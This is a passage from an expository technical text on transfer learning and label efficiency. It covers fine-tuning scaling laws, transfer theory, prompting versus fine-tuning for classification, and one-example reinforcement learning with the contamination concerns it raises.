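The benefit faded once the models that had skipped the first stage formed their own induction circuits, between about 15 and 30 million words. In one set of runs, the advantage from English peaked at about 30 percent and was 4 percent after 100 million words. The advantage from part-of-speech tags fell from 17 percent to zero. The bracket language gave a smaller early benefit that didn't depend on induction. It peaked at about 15 percent and had settled at about 5 percent after 100 million words. By 300 million words, the best model that started on brackets was ahead of the best one that started on English.

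Models whose first stage had only a million words of natural language were 24 to 51 percent worse than the baseline after 10 and 30 million words, and still 6 to 13 percent worse after 100 million. Fittschen and colleagues don't know why. The same experimental design therefore produced curves that met, curves that crossed, and a lead that lasted until measurement ended. The outcome depended on what the models learned in the first stage and whether the baseline would soon learn the same thing.

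The experiment concerns text prediction, but the same reasoning applies to MT-DNN. Its main advantage on SNLI is that it can already sort sentence pairs into three classes. BERT can learn to do the same from SNLI's labels, given enough of them.

### When the gap closes slowly or not at all

Other studies have fitted formulas that imply a different outcome. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took 15 versions of a model with 2.8 billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each on very small samples of five datasets. The law he fitted was

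L = (A p^(−α) + G) f^(−β) + E

where p is the number of pretraining steps and f the amount of fine-tuning data. The term A p^(−α) shrinks as pretraining continues. G, the transfer gap, is what would remain after unlimited pretraining, and only target data can reduce its effect.

In this formula the pretraining term multiplies the fine-tuning term. The loss gap between two starts falls as f^(−β), at the same rate as the rest of the removable loss, and the data multiplier stays constant:

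multiplier = [(A p₁^(−α) + G) / (A p₂^(−α) + G)]^(1/β)

For one dataset, an encyclopedia of invented people, the fitted constants imply that going from 10,000 to 143,000 pretraining steps is worth 2.4 times as much fine-tuning data, whether f is small or large. Unlimited further pretraining would be worth only another 17 percent, because G is already much larger than the pretraining term. For recent mathematics papers, G is close to zero, and unlimited pretraining would be worth about 40 times the data, though this figure is very rough because G is uncertain.

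G was low for a house cat's genome, so it doesn't simply measure how unfamiliar a dataset is. Barnett suggests that the sequence contains little that a model could learn, so there is little for it to miss in pretraining.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar law in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, with model size in place of pretraining steps. The exponent β was 0.19 for a collection of mathematics problems and 0.02 for Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining data. Ten times as much target data would remove 35 percent of the removable loss on the mathematics problems but less than 5 percent on Wikipedia. Halving the gap between a small and a large model would take 38 times as much data for the mathematics problems and about 10¹⁵ times as much for Wikipedia. The Wikipedia gap is therefore permanent in practice, although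 it shrinks to zero in the formula.

*Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) models image-classification error by adding separate terms for pretraining data, model size and fine-tuning data, instead of multiplying them. Under this formula, more fine-tuning data reduces only its own term, so a better-pretrained model keeps its full advantage.

| Form of the law | Loss gap between two starts | Data multiplier |
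|---|---|---|
| Terms add (Yang and colleagues) | stays constant | grows until the weaker start can't catch up |
| Terms multiply (Barnett) | falls as n^(−β) | stays constant |
| Pre-learned data (Lin and colleagues) | falls as n^(−2β) | falls towards 1 |

All three formulas fit their own data reasonably well. But they disagree most about datasets far larger than those in the experiments, so a good fit is little reason to trust their predictions at that scale. At least one paper, *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025), reports a direct observation of a lasting lead. Its time-series forecasting models did better when they started from language-model weights than from random ones. The models with random weights stopped improving early, while the others were still improving when training ended.

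### Fewer weights to learn, and an error that stays

A simple statistical example explains why a start that is best with few examples can be worst with many. Suppose the right answer is a weighted sum of 768 features, the length of BERT-base's output vector, plus random noise with variance 1. Fitting all 768 weights by least squares picks up some of that noise in every weight. With n examples, and n well above 768, the error beyond the unavoidable noise is about

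d / n, where d = 768

Alternatively, borrow three ready-made features from earlier training, such as a model's scores for "entails", "contradicts" and "neutral", and fit only k = 3 weights. This picks up much less noise. But the borrowed features probably don't suit the new task perfectly, so even the best weights leave some error b, the bias. The total is

k / n + b

With b = 0.01, the two errors are equal when 765 / n = 0.01, or n = 76,500. The borrowed features give the lower error only when n is below that, and adding more data can't change this because b doesn't depend on n.

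This is what happens when a researcher freezes the borrowed features and trains only an output head. Full fine-tuning can change the features too, so it can remove the bias. Suppose training starts at the borrowed solution and moves a fraction t of the way towards the least-squares fit. Ignoring the small error in the three weights, the total error is

(1 − t)² b + t² d / n

The best choice is t = b / (b + d/n), and the error is then

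d / (n + d/b)

In this example, d/b is 76,800, so the earlier training is worth 76,800 target examples, regardless of how many the user has. The formula is the same as the law of Lin and colleagues with β = 1, E = 0 and a pre-learned data size of 76,800.

| Target examples | All 768 weights from scratch | Three weights on fixed features | Fine-tuning with the best t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0768 | 0.0103 | 0.0088 |
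| 76,500 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0100 | 0.0007 |

The curves cross when the features are fixed, but meet when fine-tuning is well judged. How far fine-tuning should move the model from its start, measured by t, depends on the amount of data. The best t is 0.12 with 10,000 examples and 0.93 with a million, so the model should stay close to its start when data is scarce and move almost all the way when data is plentiful. Fine-tuning removes the bias only if all the relevant weights can change, there are enough examples to determine them, and training goes far enough. Ossification may happen because training doesn't go far enough.

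Bansal and colleagues tested their multi-task BERT on 12 new tasks. With 8 or 16 examples per label, training only the head did slightly better than training all the weights, but with 32 it did nearly three points worse.

### What the theory guarantees

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, prove a general version of the comparison with fixed features. They assume that all tasks share one ideal representation and differ only in a simple final step. A model learns the representation from t source tasks with S examples in total, then learns the final step from n target examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its error on the target task is at most

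(1/ν) √[(C(H) + t C(F)) / S] + √[C(F) / n]

where C(H) measures the complexity of the representation and C(F) that of the final step. The factor ν is larger when the source tasks are more diverse, in the sense that together they make use of all the features. With a good representation, the number of target examples needed depends only on C(F), which can be far smaller than the complexity of the whole model. This corresponds to k instead of d in the example. The first term corresponds to b. It shrinks with more source data or more varied source tasks, and no amount of target data affects it.

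The value of source data depends on how closely success on the source task implies success on the target. In *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) measure this with a transfer exponent ρ. If ρ is 1, a classifier's error on the target is at most proportional to its error on the source. If ρ is 2, an avoidable error of 1 percent on the source guarantees only that the avoidable error on the target is at most about 10 percent. Assuming that the same classifier is best for both tasks, they prove that the best achievable error is the smaller of two quantities, one that depends on the source data and one on the target data. Up to a constant factor, a learner could do as well by ignoring the less informative dataset. In the 768-weight example, combining the two sources of information at most halves the error, and this happens at the crossing point.

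*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) restates this by converting source examples into target examples, with n_P source examples worth about n_P^(1/ρ) target examples. A million source labels would be worth a million target labels if ρ is 1, a thousand if ρ is 2 and a hundred if ρ is 3. The equivalent number of target examples stays the same as the target dataset grows, so the source data matters less and less.

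Hanneke and Kpotufe show that relying on source data adds a fixed amount of error when the best classifier for the source is not the best for the target. This is probably true of the SICK dataset, which defines contradiction more narrowly.

For linear regression, *Help Me Help You* (2024) shows a worst-case limit on how much any method can gain from source data. If the best source solution has an error of up to ε₀ on the target and the noise has variance σ², no method using n target examples to fit d parameters can guarantee an error much below the smaller of dσ²/n and ε₀. Once n is large enough that dσ²/n is the smaller, the source data can improve the guarantee only by a constant factor.

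### When transfer speeds up learning itself

In the examples so far, a better start puts the model ahead on the learning curve but doesn't make the curve steeper in the long run. Standard theory has the same limitation. In *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) note that the usual error bounds have the form m^(−α) + n^(−β), where m is the amount of source data and n the amount of target data. More pretraining reduces the first term but leaves β unchanged. They prove that β can improve with m if the pretrained model can be adapted by inserting an extra component between its features and its head, and if that component gets simpler as pretraining grows.

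Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, give precise conditions for a linear model. They fit weights to the source data, then fit the target data with a penalty for moving away from the source weights. The true weights are the same for both tasks, but the variance of the k-th input direction falls as k^(−a) in the source and as k^(−b) in the target. The target dataset has n examples and the source has n^γ.

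Using both datasets gives a faster rate than using either alone when

b − a > 1 and γ_c < γ < 1, where γ_c = 1 − (b − a) / (1 + 2s)

and s describes how quickly the signal fades across the target's input directions. The first condition means that the source inputs vary much more than the target inputs in the minor directions, so they reveal weights that the target data hardly touches. The second means that the source dataset has to keep growing along with the target dataset, though more slowly.

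In one of their settings, a is 2, b is 6 and s is 3.6, which makes γ_c about 0.51. If γ is 0.75, a tenfold increase in target data comes with a 5.6-fold increase in source data. Under the formulas, the error then falls by a factor of 8.7 with transfer, 7.6 with target data alone and 5.6 with source data alone, so transfer improves the rate modestly. A source dataset of fixed size, such as MT-DNN's, has γ = 0, which is always below γ_c in their model, so it can't improve the rate.

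Shabanzadeh and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in GPT-2 small (124 million weights), which they pretrained on educational web text and fine-tuned on 2 million to 67 million tokens of Python. With the source data fixed at about 15 million tokens, the fine-tuned model had a lower loss than a model trained on Python alone when there was little Python, but the gap closed gradually as the amount of Python grew. When the source data grew with the target data, the fine-tuned model's loss could fall faster than with fixed source data or Python alone, at least at the smaller sizes and with a single pass through the Python data. This advantage in speed shrank when the models made the number of passes that gave the lowest validation loss. As in the earlier comparisons of starting points, part of what looks like faster learning from data is faster progress per gradient step.

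### Ceilings on accuracy

The accuracy gap would shrink even if the data multiplier stayed constant. No model can score above 100 percent, and on most datasets the practical ceiling is lower because some labels are wrong or debatable. Suppose the ceiling is 92 percent, the weaker start is 40 points below it with 500 examples, and each tenfold increase in data halves its distance from the ceiling. Suppose also that the stronger start always matches what the weaker one would score with ten times the data. The gap between them is then 20 points at 500 examples, 10 points at 5,000, and 5 points at 50,000.

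| Target examples | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker start, accuracy (%) | 52 | 72 | 82 | 87 |
| Stronger start, accuracy (%) | 72 | 82 | 87 | 89.5 |
| Accuracy gap (points) | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Data multiplier | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The accuracy gap falls by seven-eighths, although the stronger start's advantage in terms of data does not shrink. It would still save 4.5 million labels at the right-hand end, so looking only at accuracy could wrongly suggest that the starting point no longer matters.

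Both effects shrink the gap on SNLI. With the constants fitted above, BERT's error would be about 7.8 percent if it had 29 times as many examples as the 10 percent sample. If the multiplier stayed at 29, the gap at 10 percent of the data would therefore be about 5.5 points. The measured gap is 1.7 points, so the ceiling accounts for most of the fall from 29.6 points, but MT-DNN's data advantage has also shrunk.

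The fourth premise therefore fails as a claim about data size, because a gap at 0.1 percent of the data doesn't determine the gap at 10 or 100 percent, or even which starting point will be ahead. The remedy is to measure performance at several data sizes. Hernandez and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on 1 and 10 percent of an existing dataset before paying for more labels. Lin and colleagues propose a method for choosing among models. It fine-tunes each model on the largest sample the budget allows, then keeps halving the sample until the results no longer follow a straight line on logarithmic axes. It extends that line to the full dataset and picks the model with the lowest predicted loss. In their tests, the method found a nearly optimal model with hundreds of times less computation than fine-tuning every candidate on all the data.

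## Using a few labels with large language models

The MT-DNN curves come from BERT-base, but people with a new classification task now often begin with a much larger, instruction-tuned model. Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model further on a huge variety of tasks, each with an instruction in words and an answer in text. This is multi-task training on a far larger scale than MT-DNN's nine datasets, so most users start from a multi-task model whether or not they think about it.

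Putting everything into text also removes much of the naming problem, because an instruction-tuned model answers with the label itself, such as "entails", and the prompt can define that label. Accuracy is therefore often high before any target labels are used. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics. With only an instruction, four of the models had F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.91. (F1 combines the share of times a model is right when it assigns a label with the share of that label's true cases it finds.) Plain BERT with an untrained head would get about a quarter of the articles right.

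Labels can still improve such a model, in three main ways:

- Examples in the prompt. The user puts a few labelled items before the one to classify. The weights stay as they are.
- Calibration or prompt search. Calibration learns a correction for each label, so that the chosen label is the one with the highest log p(y | x) + b_y, where b_y is the correction for label y. This can fix a general bias towards some labels, but little else. Prompt search tries many wordings of the question and keeps those that score best on labelled data.
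- Weight updates. The user fine-tunes the model, usually with LoRA.

### How many examples a prompt is worth

Before instruction tuning was widespread, Le Scao and Rush (2021) tried to measure how many labeled examples an instruction is worth in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model with 355 million weights, in two ways. One used an ordinary new output head. The other turned each input into a text with a blank and trained the model to fill it with a word representing the correct label. For example, a yes-or-no question about a passage became the passage, the question and a blank for "yes" or "no". They used between 10 examples and the full dataset, ran each setting four times, and always trained for at least 250 updates, which should have avoided the undertraining that may have affected BERT in the MT-DNN experiment.

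Their measure is a relative of the data multiplier, but it takes the difference between two sample sizes instead of their ratio. If the model with a head needs H(a) examples to reach accuracy a, and the prompted model needs P(a), the average advantage is

1 / (a₂ − a₁) × ∫ [H(a) − P(a)] da

where the integral runs over the range of accuracies, a₁ to a₂, that both models reach. On MultiNLI, the prompt was worth about 3,500 examples. If that saving were the same everywhere on the curve, the multiplier would be 8 for someone with 500 labelled pairs and 1.07 for someone with 50,000.

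| Average advantage in examples | MultiNLI | BoolQ | RTE | CB | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt over new head | 3,506 | 752 | 282 | 90 | −424 |
| Prompt over the same prompt with meaningless label words | 150 | 299 | 404 | 78 | −354 |
| Prompt with meaningless label words over new head | 3,355 | 453 | −122 | 12 | −70 |

The lower rows come from a control in which Le Scao and Rush replaced words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. On MultiNLI, this reduced the prompt's advantage by only about 150 examples, with an uncertainty of 252. That fits the earlier calculation that a model needs few labels to learn which name goes with which group. Most of the advantage there must come from the rest of the prompt, perhaps because RoBERTa learned to fill in blanks during pretraining. On CB, an inference dataset with only 250 examples, meaningful label words account for nearly all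 of the advantage. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the prompt lowered performance.

### Prompted models in place of 24 published ones

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan ran a much broader test in November 2026. They used typed decision models, which take a text and a question with listed options and return a probability for each option. The main one was Jev, from the company TypeSafe. They took 24 recent language-processing papers, replaced each paper's own model with Jev, and kept the paper's test data, label definitions and scoring. This gave 46 English test sets.

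With a prompt and no labels, Jev matched or beat the published score on 12 of the 46 test sets, counting anything within half a point as a match. The median result was 86 percent of the published score. Jev matched or beat all eight of the published methods that had not trained on the task's own labels, but only 4 of the 38 that had. A large labelled training set therefore still usually beats a good prompt. These results don't show how often a prompt is enough for tasks in general, because Šuppa and Kopčan picked 15 of the papers as likely hard cases. They also didn't check whether the models had already seen any of the test data.

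They then took 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short of the published score and measured how much of the gap 500 training labels could close. They chose eight of the tasks because the gap was large and seemed to come from the annotators' conventions, and they chose the other five by a fixed rule.

| Method | Labels | Median share of gap closed, all 13 (%) | The 5 picked by rule (%) | Tasks on which it matched the published score |
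|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, prompt only | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jev with calibration | 400 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| Jev with calibration and prompt search | 500 plus validation | 72 | 72 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa or DeBERTa | 500 plus validation | 59 | 58 | 3 |
| LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B | 500 plus validation | 97 | 100 | 6 |

Besides the 500 labels, the prompt search used 376 to 1,000 for validation, which makes 876 to 1,500 in total, so someone with exactly 500 labels should expect a somewhat worse result. Šuppa and Kopčan also developed their search on the eight hand-picked tasks, including the test data, though the identical median on the other five is reassuring.

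The prompt search collects several questions about each text and fits a logistic regression to Jev's answers, so a question can be useful even if Jev's answer to it is not the right label. This resembles training a small output head on fixed features. LoRA can also change the features, and it closed more of the gap with the same 500 training labels. The difference between Jev and Qwen doesn't seem to explain LoRA's advantage. Šuppa and Kopčan also gave the optimized questions to Qwen without changing its weights, and this closed 65 percent of the gap from Qwen's own prompt-only score.

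INLI, one of the 13 tasks, is an inference dataset with four possible labels. Jev scored 77.0 percent with a prompt and 81.8 percent with the optimized questions. The small fine-tuned model reached 85.9 percent with the same labeled examples, and the published model, trained on the full dataset, scored 92.4 percent. Natural language inference is a common task for large models, but learning this dataset's version of it still required labeled examples.

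### Unstated conventions and long lists of labels

Šuppa and Kopčan assigned a main cause to each of the 34 test sets on which Jev fell short. On 18 of them, the cause was a convention that the label's name does not reveal. In a dataset of hateful posts, for instance, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150. Models trained on SNLI had the same difficulty with SICK.

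If unstated conventions lower scores, writing them into the prompt should help. Adding 65 sentences that stated such conventions raised Jev's calibrated scores by an average of 2.5 points, which supports this explanation. But the full prompt search raised scores by 14.4 points, so either most of the information from the labels was hard to put into a sentence, or unstated conventions are only part of the cause. The list of causes is also partly a matter of judgement, since a language model drafted it and one of the researchers checked it.

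Long lists of possible answers are another obstacle. Jev reached a median of 87 percent of the published score on tasks with at most ten possible answers, but 61 percent on those with a hundred or more. It did not match the published method on any of the five test sets with more than 300 possible answers. One of these requires the model to rank 737 techniques used in cyberattacks, and a name and short description give it little information for doing so.

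In *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025) found a similar pattern in eight languages. They compared a 2023 version of GPT-4, given no examples, with a logistic regression trained on the full labelled dataset. GPT-4 did better on tweet sentiment, which has three labels, but worse on the other three tasks, which have 6, 18 and 60. They also fine-tuned a small model on ten examples per label. It did not beat GPT-4 on sentiment, beat it by over five points on the tasks with 6 and 18 labels, and scored about the same on the task with 60.

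Ten examples per label means 30 labelled items for sentiment but 600 for the 60-label task. On the six-label task, which sorts Bible verses by topic, training on 60 examples worked slightly better than training on all 860. Vajjala and Shimangaud attribute this to the few-shot training method, since the full-data classifier used a different one.

Šuppa and Kopčan couldn't tell from the task descriptions which tasks needed labels. Jev matched the published method on some tasks whose definitions referred to annotation guidelines and failed on many whose definitions looked self-explanatory. The practical way to find out is to label a test set and try a prompt on it.

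### One person's inbox

A user's own categories are an extreme case of a private convention. In *Train After You Measure*, Lucca (2026) trained two small typed decision models, with 0.8 and 4 billion weights, on labels one person had given their own emails. Lucca published five predictions before training the models and held out 135 emails for testing. The baseline was a logistic regression on counts of words and letter sequences, with no pretraining. The table gives the percentage accuracy at identifying the type of message.

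| Training labels | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 587 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | – | 68.1 | 70.4 | 74.1 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| 0.8-billion-weight model | 52.6 | 49.3 | 67.4 | 70.4 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 74.1 |
| 4-billion-weight model | 53.3 | – | 69.6 | – | – | 77.8 | 76.7 |

Without labels, both models did worse than always giving the most common type, which scores 58.5 percent. The pretrained 0.8-billion-weight model needed about 118 labels to match the logistic regression with 50, based on linear interpolation on the logarithmic axis. It was ahead with 300 labels, but its accuracy peaked at 400 and then fell by 4.4 points.

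That fall amounts to six emails, and the 95 percent interval around a single score is about 15 points wide, so the result doesn't show that the extra 187 labels did harm. The gains do seem to have mostly stopped by 300 or 400 labels. This was the only prediction that came true, and it could be confirmed only for the smaller model because Lucca tested the larger one at too few training set sizes.

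The other predictions failed, two of them because the models did better than Lucca had expected. The smaller model beat the baseline at some sizes, and some runs recognised spam even though the training emails contained only eight examples of it. Lucca had also predicted that the larger model would lead by at least three points at every size from 300 labels upwards, but it led by only 2.6 points at 400. The smaller model's stated probabilities were less reliable than predicted. On three yes-or-no questions that control what the email assistant does, such as whether a message needs a reply, the logistic regression was better on average at every size. With all the labels, it scored 93.1 percent, against 90.4 and 89.9 for the two models.

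### When more training examples stop helping

Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser (2026), in *Transforming the Voice of the Customer*, found a clearer plateau in a writing task. Market researchers read product reviews and turn them into short statements of what customers need. A review of a wood stain might yield "Able to see what surface areas I have already covered". When prompted, Vicuna 13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, wrote "Easy to see coverage", which is relevant but too vague to help a product designer. After the model was fine-tuned on professional examples from other product categories, professional evaluators in a blind test accepted its statements as customer needs at least as often as the analysts' own.

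Performance improved steadily from 75 to 600 training examples, but not beyond that. Drawing the 600 from ten product categories instead of four made little difference. These results come from a trained classifier, because professional evaluations of every version would have cost too much. The classifier had reproduced the evaluators' judgements well, but it could miss improvements that an expert would notice.

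The plateau makes sense if the examples mainly teach a convention. Timoshenko and colleagues tested this by prompting the fine-tuned model to explain why it is important to look beyond the specific solution a customer suggests. The output was "Able to look beyond the specific solution a customer suggests", which restates the question as a customer need. The original model had produced a sensible explanation. Fine-tuning had taught a way of rewriting text, and 600 examples may be enough for that. A detailed prompt with ten examples did not get the same result, but a fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion weights did about as well as one with 14 billion.

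Smaller sets of examples can have more mixed effects. In *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting*, Walsh, Mamidanna and colleagues (2025) used 148 examples to train models to grade short answers from students and other adult learners. The models had to decide which of several concepts each answer demonstrated.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.2 | 93.6 | 55.0 | 0.68 |
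| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 78.9 | 74.9 | 74.1 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7 | 49.3 | 10.6 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 57.1 | 45.9 | 37.3 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with synthetic examples too | 72.1 | 66.3 | 65.0 | 0.65 |

Precision is the share of the concepts the model credited that deserved credit, and recall is the share of deserving concepts that it credited. Fine-tuning made GPT-4o-mini more lenient, which raised recall and F1 but lowered precision and accuracy. Calibration might have produced much of the same change without updating the weights. Llama gained far more from the 148 examples plus about a thousand written by another language model, which cost 45 cents, than from the 148 alone.

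### Training a model to use examples in its prompt

Walsh and colleagues also come close to testing a meta-learned start at this scale. Each training example was a prompt containing between 1 and 40 graded answers from one lesson (the support set), followed by another answer from the same lesson to grade (the query). The test lessons were not used in training, so the model had to work out each new lesson's grading standard from the examples in its prompt. Unlike MAML, this approach adapts to a new lesson without gradient steps.

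The results give this approach some support. On a lesson about electronics, the original GPT-4o-mini did not improve as Walsh and colleagues added graded answers to the prompt. The fine-tuned version started well below the original and improved until it caught up, so it had apparently learned to use the examples but gained nothing overall on that lesson. Walsh and colleagues did not train a version on the same answers without examples in the prompt, so their results cannot separate the effect of this training format from that of extra labels. The earlier results for meta-learned LoRA are no more encouraging.

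Without such training, more examples in the prompt can help, do nothing or hurt. These are the F1 scores that Dwivedi and Soni found on news topics:

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
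| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

One example shows only one of the four topics, so the jump for Llama 3.1 8B can't have come from learning to tell them apart. The example more likely showed the model what an answer should look like. The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini could be due to chance. The losses for the two other Llama models are much larger, but Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed selection of examples at each size, so a different selection might have given a different curve. They also found that their first program for reading the answers had missed many labels in Llama 3.3's longer replies, which made the model's losses look far worse than they were.

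Adding more examples also gave mixed results in *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models on classifying software requirements with up to 160 examples in the prompt. On the larger of its two datasets, GPT-4o and three other models did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, while Mistral-7B kept improving. The smallest model, with 3 billion weights, got worse from the start. For each new item, the method picked the most similar examples from a larger labelled pool, so a prompt with 10 examples relied on many more than 10 labels.

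### Reinforcement learning on one example

The most extreme result with few labels comes from mathematics. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used a single problem to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model already specialised in mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6 to 35.7 percent. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave 73.6 and 35.9 percent, so the other 1,208 problems added almost nothing to accuracy on these benchmarks.

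The method is reinforcement learning with a checkable reward. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training then makes a solution more or less likely according to its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

calculated within a group of eight attempts. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of the same problem, so every step used 1,024 attempts. A run of 1,860 steps therefore involved about 1.9 million attempts, all checked against one label. It saves labels, but not computation.

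One of the most successful training problems asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Before training on it, the model could already do nearly all of the problem. It answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8 percent of 128 attempts, and this value is more accurate than the dataset's answer of 12.8. The problem can hardly have taught the model the algebra, geometry and number theory in which its scores also improved.

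Wang and colleagues first ranked the 1,209 problems by training on all of them, which uses far more than one label. But this selection doesn't matter much. When they trained on 14 problems separately, 12 raised MATH500 accuracy by at least 28 points. The other two, one with a wrong label and one so hard that the model almost never earned a reward, still raised it by 18 and 9 points. Wang and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report from each run by its score on the benchmarks themselves, so all the scores are somewhat too high.

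Their controls changed the loss and the label on the sail problem:

| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 36.0 |
| Full method, label 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Full method, label 12.7 | 73.4 |
| Reward only, without the other parts of the loss | 71.8 |
| Full method, a wrong label the model never guesses | 64.4 |
| No reward, only a push towards more varied outputs | 63.4 |
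| Full method, label 4 (wrong, but sometimes guessed) | 57.0 |

The model gained 27.4 points from 20 steps of training that used no answer. This explains why an unguessable label did so little damage. No attempt earned a reward, so training only encouraged variety. The guessable wrong answer did more damage because training rewarded it. The correct label raised the score about ten points above what the model reached without any reward.

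Part of the rest probably came from format. On one test problem, the untrained model copied out the question, repeated a meaningless word and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues think that learning to answer in the proper format explains much of the gain from some single problems and from the full dataset. With the sail problem, they found a further improvement that format didn't explain.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked better than any natural one.

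### Random rewards and memorised answers

A model that gains 27 points without a reward may also gain from a misleading one. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, random rewards raised the MATH500 score of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

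One explanation is that the Qwen models had seen MATH500 before. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text for 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8 percent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that researchers have found this contamination only in evaluation sets such as MATH500, and argues that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are. But the striking gains appeared on MATH500, so contamination remains a concern.

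The one-example results also look less impressive on AIME 2025. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sail problem raised its score from 6.7 to 10.8 percent, while training on the 1,209 problems raised it to 14.6 percent. The competition has only 30 questions, so the difference between the two trained scores is about one question. Still, more training examples may help on problems that the model has never seen.

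Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, however. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated new arithmetic problems and trained public checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights. They compared a checkpoint from the end of general pretraining with one from slightly later, after the model had begun training on a more selective mixture of data. Both learned from the same solutions with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint wrote the solutions, its accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 points, and the earlier checkpoint's rose by 2.9. The rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so the gap must come from differences between the checkpoints that existed before this training.

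In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random text. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23 percent. Picking the best run requires correct answers, which are also labels, so the 68.5 percent figure should be read with some caution. In the experiment with shared solutions, the average gains were far smaller than the best ones.

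This is strong evidence that training can bring out skills a model already has, with very little information about the target task. The same study also shows that low zero-label accuracy can mean either that a model lacks a skill or that it has the skill but doesn't yet use it. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints both scored 3.5 percent before training, but with the same correct rewards, one reached 8.5 percent in its best run and the other 55 percent.

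The fourth premise fails across models as well as across data sizes, because the same labels can improve some models much more than others. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 40.8 percent on MATH500, slightly above Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's 36.0. Training on the sail problem then raised Llama's score by 5 points and Qwen's by 38.
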